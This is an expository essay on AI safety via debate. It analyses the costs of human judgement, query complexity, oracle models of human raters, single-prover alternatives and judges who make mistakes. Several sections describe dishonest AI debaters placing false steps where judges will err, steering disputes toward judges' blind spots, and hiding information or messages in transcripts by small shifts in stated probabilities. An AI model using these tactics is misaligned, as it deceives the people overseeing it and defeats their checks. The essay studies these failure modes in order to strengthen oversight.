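At K = 1 the thinner margin raises the number of debates needed for 99 per cent confidence from 130 to about 420. The total is then about 25 million judgements, a hundredth of the earlier figure, and more careful work would surely lower it again. The growth with K² is harder to remove from this protocol, because shading of size 1/K at every step can change the answer. The judge must therefore be able to detect a gap of about that size in one probability, which takes on the order of K² random samples when opinion is evenly split.

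*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It uses a slightly different Lipschitz condition from the paper's and counts only oracle queries as time. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones.

Not every debate would need the full number of human judgements. If both debaters follow the protocol, Bob raises a dispute in at most about one debate in 25. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to use no human judgements at all: people would accept Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection. The human judging would therefore happen mostly during training, where the judge's rulings teach the debaters that shading does not help them. Questions on which people agree also need fewer judgements.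 When 99 raters in 100 give the same answer, the variance is 25 times smaller than on an evenly split question, so the sample needed for a given precision is also about 25 times smaller. Developers could also replace most raters with a model trained to predict them, as they commonly do when they train systems on human feedback. The number of samples would then hardly matter, but the protocol would also enforce the model's mistakes.

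The constants also affect the debaters. To follow the protocol, an honest debater must state each probability to within 1/(8d), which is a twelfth of a percentage point when K = 1. In the proof, it does this by drawing 192 d² log(100T) simulated answers at every step. For a procedure of a million steps, that is 80 million per step and 80 trillion in all. A language model that could predict the share of raters directly would not need to sample, but it would still need that accuracy.

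Holland and colleagues found another problem with the tolerance. Alice can shift every stated probability by up to 1/(16d), which is 1/2,400 when K = 1, with little effect on her chance of winning. If the direction of the shift depends on a hidden fact, the transcript reveals more about that fact to the judge as the rounds go on. In their example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe could carry a running hint that neglected maintenance is to blame. They propose letting Bob challenge a persistent shift over the last W rounds. This catches shifts √W times smaller, but the judge has to audit W rounds instead of one.

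In the slides for their conference talk, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the cost of human judgement as a challenge and ask for "tight quantitative bounds" on the number of queries. The bound they give is O(1). This means one question if the judge always gives the same answer to the same question, but if the judge's answers vary, the number depends on K and may not be small.

### Reading a logarithmic number of bits

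*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort in another unit, the number of bits the judge reads. For a yes-or-no function f on questions of n bits, the Debate Query Complexity of f is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate gives the right answer on every question while the judge reads at most ℓ bits of the question and transcript combined. The judge may use the bits already read to choose which bit to read next, and the transcript can be any length.

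The main theorem is that the functions with a Debate Query Complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. An algorithm in this class uses polynomial space and receives a helper string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. Theorem 1 extends to this class if the judge also has the helper string, so any problem that debate can efficiently decide needs a judge who reads only O(log n) bits.

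The proof hands the judge's own work over to the debaters:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate. The old judge would now read the whole transcript and compute a verdict. A circuit of m gates can do that computation, with m polynomial in n.
2. Alice writes down the value of every gate in that circuit.
3. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if it already shows that Alice has lost.
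4. The new judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log m bits, and then three more bits: the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs.

If Alice evaluated the circuit correctly, Bob can point only to its verdict, and only if that verdict is in his favour. If she did not, at least one gate is wrong and Bob can find it.

The other half of the theorem is that debates whose judge reads only O(log n) bits can decide only problems in PSPACE/poly. Each bit read has two possible values, so if a judge reads a·log n bits, there are fewer than nᵃ positions it might ever look at. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never look at, and the honest debater imagines an arbitrary reply in each skipped round. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as the helper string, can describe everything the judge might do.

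The hidden constants are too small to matter here. The bound is log m + 3 bits, where m is the number of gates in the old judge's circuit. For a question of a million bits, a circuit with n² gates gives 43 bits, and one with n³ gates gives 63. The "around 20 queries" in the paper's conclusion is a lower bound, since any function that depends on all n input bits needs at least log n. A judge who picks positions at random needs at least log n − 3, or about 17. For a person, the difference between 20 and 63 bits is negligible.

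The log n lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the number of questions does not grow with n, because the two theorems count different things. Most of the 43 bits are Bob's pointer, an address in the transcript. Doubly-efficient debate has the same pointer but counts it toward the judge's running time. Its question count includes only questions that go to a person.

The paper concludes that the human effort required scales with log n. That follows only if each bit takes a person the same small effort, which depends on what the bit is. In the proof, each bit is a value on a wire. A judge who sees two inputs of 1 entering an "and" gate with a claimed output of 0 can rule against Alice at once, without knowing what the debate was about. The ruling is sound if the circuit really computes the old judge's verdict, if Alice could not alter her values after seeing the pointer,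 and if Bob looked for the error competently. But the judge has not learned, say, where a back door is or why the code contains one. That doesn't matter to an overseer who only needs a verdict, but the three bits are of no use to one who has to repair the program.

When the judge is a person, there is also no circuit to write out, so the smallest thing Alice can give the judge is a question in words. The question may be long even if the answer is one bit. Suppose a clause in a contract uses five defined terms, each with half a page of definition. The reviewer has to read about three pages to give one bit. In doubly-efficient debate, l is the length of the longest question, and the judge's time grows with both l and log T. The number of questions is constant, but for each one the judge must read as many pages as a person needs to answer it well. Splitting a procedure into smaller steps can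 reduce the context each question needs, but some questions are hard to split, such as whether a long document as a whole gives a misleading impression. *Debate is efficient with your time* does not count human judgements, and it lists their effect on the total as an open problem.

### Measured overheads in verifiable computation

In the neighbouring field of verifiable computation, engineers have measured the constant factors and reduced them. Suppose a client pays a cloud provider to run a program and wants to check the result without running it again. The theory that makes this possible rests on probabilistically checkable proofs. By a theorem from the early 1990s, anyone who has a solution to a problem in NP can encode it so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of catching a false one. Most of the computation fell to the other party, who had to produce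 the encoded proof.

For about two decades that overhead made the theorem useless in practice. In 2012 Srinath Setty, Michael Walfish and colleagues built a working system called Pepper, and reported that it needed 20 orders of magnitude less computation than earlier constructions. A year later Bryan Parno and colleagues presented Pinocchio, whose proofs were 288 bytes long for any program and took about ten milliseconds to check. In 2015 Walfish and Andrew Blumberg surveyed the field in *Verifying Computations without Reexecuting Them*, whose subtitle goes only as far as "near practicality". Checking had become fast, but producing a proof still typically took thousands of times as much computation as running the program, or far more, and many systems needed a long set-up for each program that was worthwhile only over many runs. By 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove that a language model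 with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, taking just under 15 minutes per proof.

That history shows that a first constant can be 10²⁰ times larger than necessary. It is weaker evidence about debates with human judges, because nearly all the gains came from shortening the translation of a program into equations or from reducing the computation needed to test them. The equations are over a finite set of numbers and are arranged so that a false result almost always fails a test at a random point. Such a translation needs an exact definition of every step, so nobody can write one for whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the whole family of methods covers only tasks with mathematically precise definitions.

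Refereed delegation is a closer relative of debate. The client hires two or more providers and gets the right result as long as one of them is honest. If they disagree, the client uses binary search to find the first step where their runs differ, then executes that step itself. For a run of 10¹⁵ steps, the search takes about 50 rounds. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum built a version for ordinary Windows programs in 2011 and found it efficient enough for commercial clouds. The providers do little extra computation by the standards of proof systems. At least two of them run the program, and each keeps short cryptographic fingerprints of the program's state so that it cannot change its account of the run during a dispute.

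Arasu Arun and colleagues adapted this method to machine learning in 2025, in a system called Verde that settles disputes about training or running a model. They had to solve a problem that older programs seldom raised. Two honest providers with different graphics processors can get slightly different results from the same model, because the processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The referee would then see a disagreement even though nobody had cheated. Verde comes with a library that fixes the order of the additions so that honest runs match to the last bit. This slows the computation somewhat.

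Refereed delegation needs much less than the proof systems. It has no equations, and the referee can treat the disputed step as a black box, as long as the box gives the same output every time. If a person answers the disputed step, refereed delegation becomes the first protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the person answers one question. The 19.9 million answers come from their proof for the case where the step is not reproducible.

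Overseers could get some reproducibility in the way Verde does. They could appoint a fixed panel of 1,000 raters, record each member's answer to a disputed question, and treat that record as final. The judge could then find the exact share of yes answers with 1,000 questions, whatever K is. The debaters would still need to predict that share, and any mistake that most of the panel shared would be treated as true in every debate that depended on it.

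## Claims in ordinary language and the human judge as a black box

Theorem 1 applies only to problems with an exact definition. "Prime" has one, so people who disagree about whether 1,022,117 is prime can settle the matter by testing the number against it. If they disagree about whether a plan is safe, they may have nothing to test it against. Nobody has written down the set of safe plans, so it makes no sense to ask whether that set is in PSPACE. Premise 3 is that overseers' questions are formal predicates, like whether a number is prime.

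Some oversight questions have exact definitions. For example, an overseer might ask whether a given program, run on a given input for a billion steps, ever opens a connection to an address outside a fixed list. Theorem 1 covers that question. But the program could open no such connection and still write a password to a log file that another program uploads overnight. The overseer wanted to know whether the program was safe, and picked the question about addresses because it had an exact definition. The theorem doesn't help the overseer judge whether a program that passes this test is safe.

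### Vague words and missing concepts

"Safe" is also vague. A one in a thousand chance of injury may be acceptable in a mine but not in a playground, and reasonable people draw the line in different places. Irving and colleagues' partial answer to such questions is to instruct the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that she cannot offset with an advantage of Alaska. Developers would notice if pleading ignorance always won, which would make debate useless, but they might miss a case where Alice should have pleaded ignorance and Bob failed to point it out.

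A judge may also lack the concepts that a question depends on. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob defends the lemma by citing a theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, for example that the free functor from sets to groups is unique because forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, so Alice loses if she accepts the premises but denies the conclusion.

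This works because mathematicians have already put their concepts into a form that people can handle mechanically. Irving and colleagues still expect readers to be uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. The difficulty is greater outside mathematics because people routinely reason with concepts that nobody can formalise. Some judgements also weigh many kinds of evidence. A debate can handle these if the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, since Alice can state her total and Bob can dispute one part of it. Irving and colleagues don't know whether debate can handle such judgements in general. An argument might also depend on a method of reasoning that no human yet understands, in which case the debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound.

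They write that the complexity analogy suggests a sophisticated enough judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions. But they warn that the result may not hold when AI systems need "powerful but informal reasoning", or when people cannot formalise their criteria for judgement. Deciding whether a plan is safe probably involves both informal reasoning and criteria that people cannot formalise.

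### Defining the right answer by consulting people

The standard fix is to leave human judgement undefined and treat it as an oracle, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. They define the right answer to a question as whatever a procedure M outputs when the oracle O answers its queries. O represents the people who answer, and can also represent search results, camera readings or the output of other software. If M is a checklist for reviewing plans, "this plan is safe" becomes "this checklist ends in approval when these people answer its questions".

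The new claim is either true or false, although "safe" still has no definition. If people's answers vary, the claim is about the probability of approval. The proof of Theorem 1 barely changes. The debaters still choose values in turn, but the judge can consult the oracle when checking the final formula, and the machine with polynomial memory can consult the same oracle.

The oracle also lets us show that debate adds power without assuming that PSPACE is larger than P. Suppose that a contract has 1,024 clauses and M approves it only if people accept every clause. A judge working alone has to ask people about all 1,024, because any clause left out might be the one they would reject. In a debate, Bob names one clause that he says they would reject, and the judge asks only about that one. This advantage follows from counting questions, but it assumes that people's answer on one clause gives no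 information about their answer on another, which is rarely quite true.

After this repair, the theorem guarantees agreement with human judgement rather than truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as showing that an outcome came from a reasoning process "that the verifier would endorse". Suppose a checklist for maternity hospitals in 1850 used the leading physicians of the day as the oracle, and one item asked whether doctors could safely go from autopsies to deliveries without washing their hands. Most physicians would have said yes, and a debater that knew about bacteria would also know that. Because the honest debater in this model is the one that correctly reports what the procedure would output, it would argue that the hospital passes.

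A better procedure could have gotten a better answer from the same physicians. Ignaz Semmelweis had figures from Vienna showing that deaths from childbed fever fell after doctors began washing their hands in 1847. A checklist that showed the oracle those figures and asked only which group of patients died more often might have led to the truth. How close the "right answer" comes to the truth therefore depends on how M divides up the question and what it shows to the people who answer. Overseers have to get that right before the debate starts, and they can't learn from any theorem about debate whether they have. They also have to choose the people. Two panels with different views are two different oracles, so one can judge a plan safe that the other judges unsafe.

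The model also assumes that M exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that very capable AI systems may be able to do computations without leaving a manageably short record that people could check. If a system recognises a dangerous plan the way a person recognises a face, it may have no reasoning to write down for people to check.

### Why people need two debaters and formulas need one

A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle. *Beautiful Structures* (2014), an appreciation of the complexity theorist Alan Selman's work, describes this as a fair change to the "ground rules" because all machines get the same access. Theorem 1 relativises, but the theorem that IP = PSPACE does not. If it did, the second debater would be unnecessary.

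In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning one prover, such as an AI system, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and tries to deceive the judge. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. The judge must make random choices and accept a tiny chance of error. An overseer would therefore not need two evenly matched debaters to settle a question such as how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰.

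The proof turns logic into arithmetic. Suppose, for example, the prover claims that three of the four ways of setting a and b make the formula "a or b" true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a or b" has the same value as the polynomial a + b − ab, so the claim is that the polynomial's four values add up to 3. The judge and the prover do all their arithmetic in a finite field. In this example, the field is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and any result outside that range is brought back into it by adding or subtracting multiples of 101.

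1. The prover adds up the polynomial over both values of b, leaving a open, and sends the result, a + 1. The judge puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and checks that 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100 for a, say 7. The line that the prover sent has the value 8 there.
3. The prover now has to justify the 8. It sends the polynomial with a fixed at 7, which is 7 − 6b. The judge checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1, which are 7 and 1, add up to 8.
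4. The judge picks a random number for b, say 5. The line from step 3 gives −23, which wraps round to 78. The judge computes a + b − ab directly at a = 7 and b = 5, and also gets 78.

A prover that claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line has at most a 1 in 101 chance of matching the true one at the judge's random number. If they don't match, the prover has to send another false line in step 3 to defend a false value, and step 4 is likely to expose it. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, but the judge needs only 100 rounds and has to evaluate the formula only once. The full proof uses the same method for formulas that mix "there is" and "for every", with extra steps that keep the polynomials from becoming too complicated.

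Now suppose a person's judgment takes the place of the formula "a or b". Let a mean that a clause caps the supplier's liability and b mean that it lets the supplier raise prices, and suppose people call a clause unfair if it does either. The first three steps still work, but in step 4 the judge has to ask people whether a clause is unfair when a is 7 and b is 5, and no such clause exists. The judge could calculate 78 from people's answers for all four real cases, but with 100 features that would take 2¹⁰⁰ answers. If people guessed the answers for impossible clauses, their guesses would almost certainly not fit one polynomial.

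The failure extends beyond this proof. Theorists model a completely unstructured black box as a random oracle, in which a coin flip permanently fixes the answer to each question. With probability one over those coin flips, a single prover reaches less than PSPACE when everyone can consult the oracle. In the example with 1,024 clauses, suppose that people would accept every clause, and that a single prover convinces a judge of this although the judge asks people about at most 100 clauses. The judge then asks about some clause in fewer than one run in ten. If people would in fact reject that clause, a lying prover could send the same messages as before, and the judge would notice only by asking about it. The liar would therefore succeed at least nine times in ten. With two debaters, Bob can point the judge to that clause.

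The same pattern holds for larger classes. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. Two provers who cannot communicate with each other can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer to a problem in NEXP, even if they are colluding, but the proof of this result also relies on finite fields and fails for a random oracle. Two competing debaters with cross-examination can do the same with any oracle.

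Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall concluded in June 2025 that a theorem about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, and as a heuristic that someone may yet find a way around. An oracle that everyone can consult models the knowledge that people have but can't explain. It doesn't model the same kind of knowledge in an AI system, which causes trouble for debaters even when the theorem relativises.

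There is also reason to be cautious about the heuristic. *Beautiful Structures* records the impression that one can do almost anything in relativised worlds, and that such results have little connection with the real one. For example, IP = PSPACE is true but fails relative to random oracles. This objection has less force in oversight, because the black box is a real person whom nobody can rewrite as a polynomial. But people, unlike random oracles, give similar answers to similar questions, so a method that fails for random oracles might work for them.

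### Dropping the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, look for conditions under which one prover is enough even with an oracle. They want to avoid debate because it needs two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, and needs one of them to be truthful. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, used the random oracle model (ROM) to show that no such method can work for every computation. This is because, as in the contract example, if the output depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

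Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same if somebody alters up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure, predicting what people would say at each step. It records every question and answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change an entry later.
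2. The prover shows, by an existing method for proving long computations briefly, that the procedure ends in yes if the recorded answers are right. The answers are now just data, so the computation has no black box in it.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to people. If any answer differs from the record, the judge rejects the claim.

If the prover falsified more than a fraction ε of the answers, the random sample misses all the false ones with probability at most 1/e², or about 14 per cent. If it falsified fewer, the output is still right. When ε is 1 per cent, the judge asks 200 questions, however long the procedure is. The protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, because one with enough could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues have another version without that weakness, but its judge must ask more questions when the procedure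 has more layers of questions that depend on earlier answers.

They argue that robustness is a natural assumption about human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few answers change doesn't mean much. They suggest that overseers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

That argument is convincing for conclusions that rest on a broad average. Suppose a procedure approves a chatbot if raters find more than half of its 1,000 replies polite, and they would find 800 polite. Reversing the result would require changing 300 answers, so the judge needs only about seven questions. But the judge could then skip the prover and ask raters about a random sample of replies. The prover is more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, as in a literature review where people assess only the studies that passed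 an earlier test. The judge cannot pick a random question from such a review without first running it.

In many safety questions, though, one changed answer can reverse the result. A contract is acceptable only if every clause is, and a program is free of back doors only if every part of it is. Majority votes barely help. If a panel of nine votes on each of 1,000 clauses, there are 9,000 answers, but a prover needs to falsify only five of them to get a bad clause through. Because the procedure is robust to only four changes in 9,000, the judge has to ask 4,500 questions, while one person could judge all the clauses by answering 1,000. Larger panels don't solve this, because a prover still needs only a bare majority of one panel, and the number of questions never falls below 4,000. Chen and colleagues leave open how to model redundancy formally and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

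The protocol also treats human judgement as a fixed function. An honest prover whose predictions each have a 1 per cent chance of differing from the rater's answer would pass all 200 checks only about 13 per cent of the time. In practice the judge would have to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest prover could exploit that tolerance.

The other condition Chen and colleagues study restricts the oracle instead of the computation, which can depend on every answer. If a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, and the oracle also answers at points that do not correspond to real questions, the judge needs only one query. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another. The judge picks a random point, queries the oracle at the first polynomial's value there, and checks the answer against the second polynomial's value. Two different low-degree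 polynomials agree at few points, so the check almost always fails if even one answer is false.

People don't satisfy this condition, because the judge's random point is again a clause where a is 7 and b is 5. A database can satisfy it, since a standard construction extends any table of zeros and ones to a low-degree polynomial. But computing the polynomial's value at a random point from scratch requires the whole table, so someone would have to collect every human answer in advance. Chen and colleagues call the result a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

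Developers can train a model to predict raters' judgments. Such a model is an explicit computation, so one prover can show what it outputs without a second debater, as the zkLLM system does. The right answer is then whatever the trained model would output.

In all these protocols, the judge knows which procedure the prover was supposed to carry out. One open problem that Chen and colleagues list is the case where the judge does not know the procedure. This is the situation when people want help with a task they don't know how to do themselves.

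### Correct verdicts with something extra in them

The theorems about debate concern who wins and place few limits on what else the debaters tell the judge. For example, in the formula "for every a there is a b such that a or b", Bob chooses a and Alice chooses b. If Bob sets a to true, Alice wins with either value of b, so she can use b to send one bit of anything she likes. Bob could prevent this by setting a to false, but he has no reason to, because he loses either way. In a debate with 100 free choices of this kind, Alice could spell out a message of about 12 characters and still win.

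Holland and colleagues built a general model of this problem. A debater has a task objective, which here is to win, and may also have a latent objective, some other effect on the judge. The debater maximises its task score plus λ times its latent score, where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective, but it considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above a set level. In their bridge example, the latent objective is the running hint about neglected maintenance. They measure the latent score as the number of bits the judge could learn about the hidden fact from the debate, beyond what the question already revealed.

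The theorems consider a persistent shift of size Δ in the probabilities that Alice states. If Δ is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the procedure really ends in yes. The information revealed about the hidden fact, however, grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to reveal. The result assumes that no step is nearly certain and that the hidden fact is uncertain to begin with.

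The shifts are tiny, so they matter only in a long debate. Suppose that K = 1, Δ is just under its limit, and each step is close to an even bet. A reader who knows what to look for and tallies the sampled answers would guess the hidden fact correctly about 53 per cent of the time after 10,000 rounds, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and about 80 per cent of the time after a million rounds. No human rater would notice such a pattern, but another AI system that read the transcripts might. Holland and colleagues count all the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge notices it.

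For human judges, the more obvious danger is that a debater can choose which true things to say. Holland and colleagues give an example in which this happens unintentionally. A program has to find one marked entry in a long list, and it checks entries at random until it finds one. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, so the answer comes from that half three times in four. The answer is always correct, but it also gives the reader about 0.19 bits of information about which half has more marked entries. A program could also be designed to favour one half when choosing what to check, and every answer would still be correct. Similarly, a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could always take its evidence from the maintenance records, and the judge would reach a correct verdict but also form a view about who was to blame.

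Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent shift over W rounds. An unbiased debater arguing for a correct yes then still wins at least three times in five, while one that shifts its figures by 1/(d√W) or more in a constant direction wins at most once in 150 debates. They say that this limits the strategy they studied but does not rule out hidden information in transcripts. The challenge works because every step has a true probability to compare with. There is no comparable figure for how often a fair account of a bridge should mention maintenance.

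They also suggest restricting access to transcripts and keeping debates short. If the judge reads only 43 bits of a transcript, as in one of the protocols that counts bits, the transcript can convey at most 43 bits about anything. But a human judge also needs pages of context for the question, and if the debaters choose or write those pages, they have plenty of room to convey a message of their own.

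## Judges who make mistakes

Premise 4 is that a real judge, like H in Theorem 1, never rules wrongly. But people make mistakes, and we can't design them to suit the problem, as we can with H.

### Choosing the judge to fit the problem

Theorem 1 lets us pick a judge to suit each problem, which is why prime counting and Go have different judges. In oversight, developers have the judges they can hire, and the questions come later. Theorem 1 doesn't show that any single judge would suit every question.

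One reply is that people can follow written instructions. Hubinger builds this into a definition in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. A training method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answers. In one strategy, the person reads a description of a simple computer's current state, looks up the rule for it in a table, and writes down the next state. Anyone who can read a table can do this, and with a different table for each problem, the same person can stand in for many judges.

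A single polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE through debate if each question comes with the rule table of a machine that solves it and enough blank tape for the computation. The debaters repeatedly halve the part of the computation they dispute until only one step is left, and the judge checks that step against the table.

But someone has to write the table. The instructions for counting primes fit on a page, but nobody has instructions for deciding whether a plan is safe. If instructions require no judgement, a computer can follow them faster than a person and with fewer mistakes. Developers need human judges mainly for questions that such instructions don't fully cover, and the reply gives no assurance that people will judge those questions correctly. Hubinger also assumes that the person can reliably solve any problem in P, which no person can do for long inputs.

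### One bad step in a million

Suppose Alice offers an argument of a million steps, and the conclusion holds only if every step is right. She and Bob halve the argument about 20 times to narrow their disagreement to one step, and the judge rules on that step. If the judge ruled correctly on 99 per cent of randomly chosen steps in testing, developers might expect 99 per cent of debates to be decided correctly too.

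A judge who is right about 99 per cent of steps would decide about 99 per cent of debates correctly if disputes landed on random steps, but the debaters choose where they land. In an argument of a million steps, this judge is wrong about some 10,000. If Alice is arguing for a false conclusion, she needs at least one false step, and she can put it where the judge will accept it. Even if Bob points to that step, as an honest debater should, the judge rules for Alice. If Alice's argument is sound, a dishonest Bob can steer the dispute to a sound step that the judge will reject. The judge can therefore decide nearly every debate wrongly when the dishonest debater knows where the judge's errors are.

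A much better judge doesn't solve the problem. If the error rate is one in a million per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a million-step argument is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, which is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

| Judge's error rate on random steps | Expected bad steps in a million | Chance of at least one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Nearly 100% |
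| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

To get the 99 per cent reliability that the developers expected, they would need a judge who errs on one step in 100 million.

These figures could be too high or too low. Errors may cluster in a few arguments. If one argument in 100 contains 100 bad steps and the rest contain none, the average is still one bad step in a million, but 99 arguments in 100 are safe. On the other hand, Alice can search through many false arguments for the same conclusion until she finds one whose flaw the judge will miss. Bob has less freedom when he attacks a sound argument, because he can only dispute the steps that Alice wrote.

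The debaters also have to find the judge's errors. Self-play can lead them to do this without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts. A 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this on a small scale. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge's mistakes involved many different digits when the six pixels were random, but in debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably caused this weakness, because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

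Debate still helped that judge a great deal. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from random pixels, but with debate the honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of images, even though the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have won. However, the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, while a debater who argues in words can make a false statement exactly where the judge is likely to believe it.

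Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same problem when AI agents do alignment research. They argue that optimisation pressure will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They also argue that agents with shared weights and training data may make more closely correlated mistakes than human researchers do, so a second agent's agreement may be weak evidence that the work is correct.

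### Random slips and shared mistakes

How much a dishonest debater can gain from a judge's mistakes depends on whether the judge would repeat them. Suppose the judge has a 1 per cent chance of error on every step, regardless of earlier errors. Then no step is more likely than another to produce an error, and a dishonest debater has a 1 per cent chance of winning whichever step the dispute comes down to. Overseers can reduce this chance by having several judges vote. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

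If nearly everyone makes the same mistake on 10,000 steps, the error is systematic, and asking more people doesn't remove it. Voting can even raise the error rate. If 60 per cent of people would get a particular step wrong, the majority of 101 randomly chosen judges gets it wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

Irving and colleagues note that a model trained on human answers can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors, so it can still learn the mistakes people share. One protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues samples many raters, but that doesn't correct the mistakes those raters share either.

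The 2018 paper discusses one source of shared mistakes, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. For example, the argument "all living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. But the premises don't establish that conclusion, since steam engines also need water and are not living things.

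Alice could open a debate with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation follows a single line of argument, and it may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since the debaters agree on that premise, they have no reason to argue about it, and the judge finds Bob unconvincing.

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Several randomly chosen judges could vote. This helps with a bias only if fewer than half of the judges share it.
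- Developers could give more weight to better judges. They cite a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, who could partly predict belief bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Different instructions might help. Dan Kahan reported in 2014 that people scored higher on science tests when the instructions asked what they knew instead of what they believed.
- Developers could train the judges, or find out which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.

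The evidence on how working conditions affect belief bias is mixed. Two of the studies they cite found that time pressure affects it, and a third did not. Another found that strong negative emotions reduced it. They also expect optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and would hurt otherwise. The theorem doesn't show which is easier, because its judge has no beliefs.

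More recent work treats bias as a general problem for oversight. *Confirmation bias: a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier results that seemed to show simple oversight methods work. It concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve, so judges will be less able to correct their biases.

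### Is there a threshold of judge quality?

Irving and colleagues respond to belief bias by claiming that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' capacity would limit debate in practice. If they are right, developers could test whether people are above that threshold and, if so, stop worrying about the judge.

If "performance" means computing power, the theorems support something like a low threshold. *Debate is efficient with your time* proved that a judge who reads only a few dozen bits and checks one gate of a circuit can settle by debate any problem that a polynomial-time judge could. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory, debate with this judge still reaches PSPACE, but they suspect that people who judge this way would be weaker or more error-prone.

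Belief bias, however, is a problem of accuracy, and Theorem 1 covers only a judge who is never wrong. The theorem extends easily to a judge who, at the end of every possible debate, gives the same ruling as H with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than a half. The honest debater plays the winning strategy, reaches a position where H would rule in its favour, and wins with probability at least 1 − ε. If the judge's errors are independent, asking the judge repeatedly and taking the majority ruling brings this probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. So this judge has to be reliably better than a coin toss at every position the debaters could reach.

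Average accuracy has no such threshold, because no fixed level short of perfection is enough for debates of every length. Take a true quantified Boolean formula with 100 variables, where Alice chooses 50 of the values and Bob chooses the other 50. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, and Alice should win. Suppose Bob follows any fixed plan, with one reply to each thing Alice might do. Alice can make her choices in 2⁵⁰ ways, so only 2⁵⁰ of the debates can occur. Suppose also that the judge wrongly rules for Bob in those debates and is right in all the others. This judge is wrong in at most one possible debate in 10¹⁵, yet Bob wins every time. With 200 variables split evenly, an error rate of one in 10³⁰ is enough for Bob to always win.

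The example shows why the threshold claim doesn't follow from the theorem. It doesn't show that people are bad judges, because human errors are unlikely to fall in exactly that pattern. To know whether people are above a threshold that matters, developers would have to know whether skilled debaters could reach any position where most people would rule wrongly.

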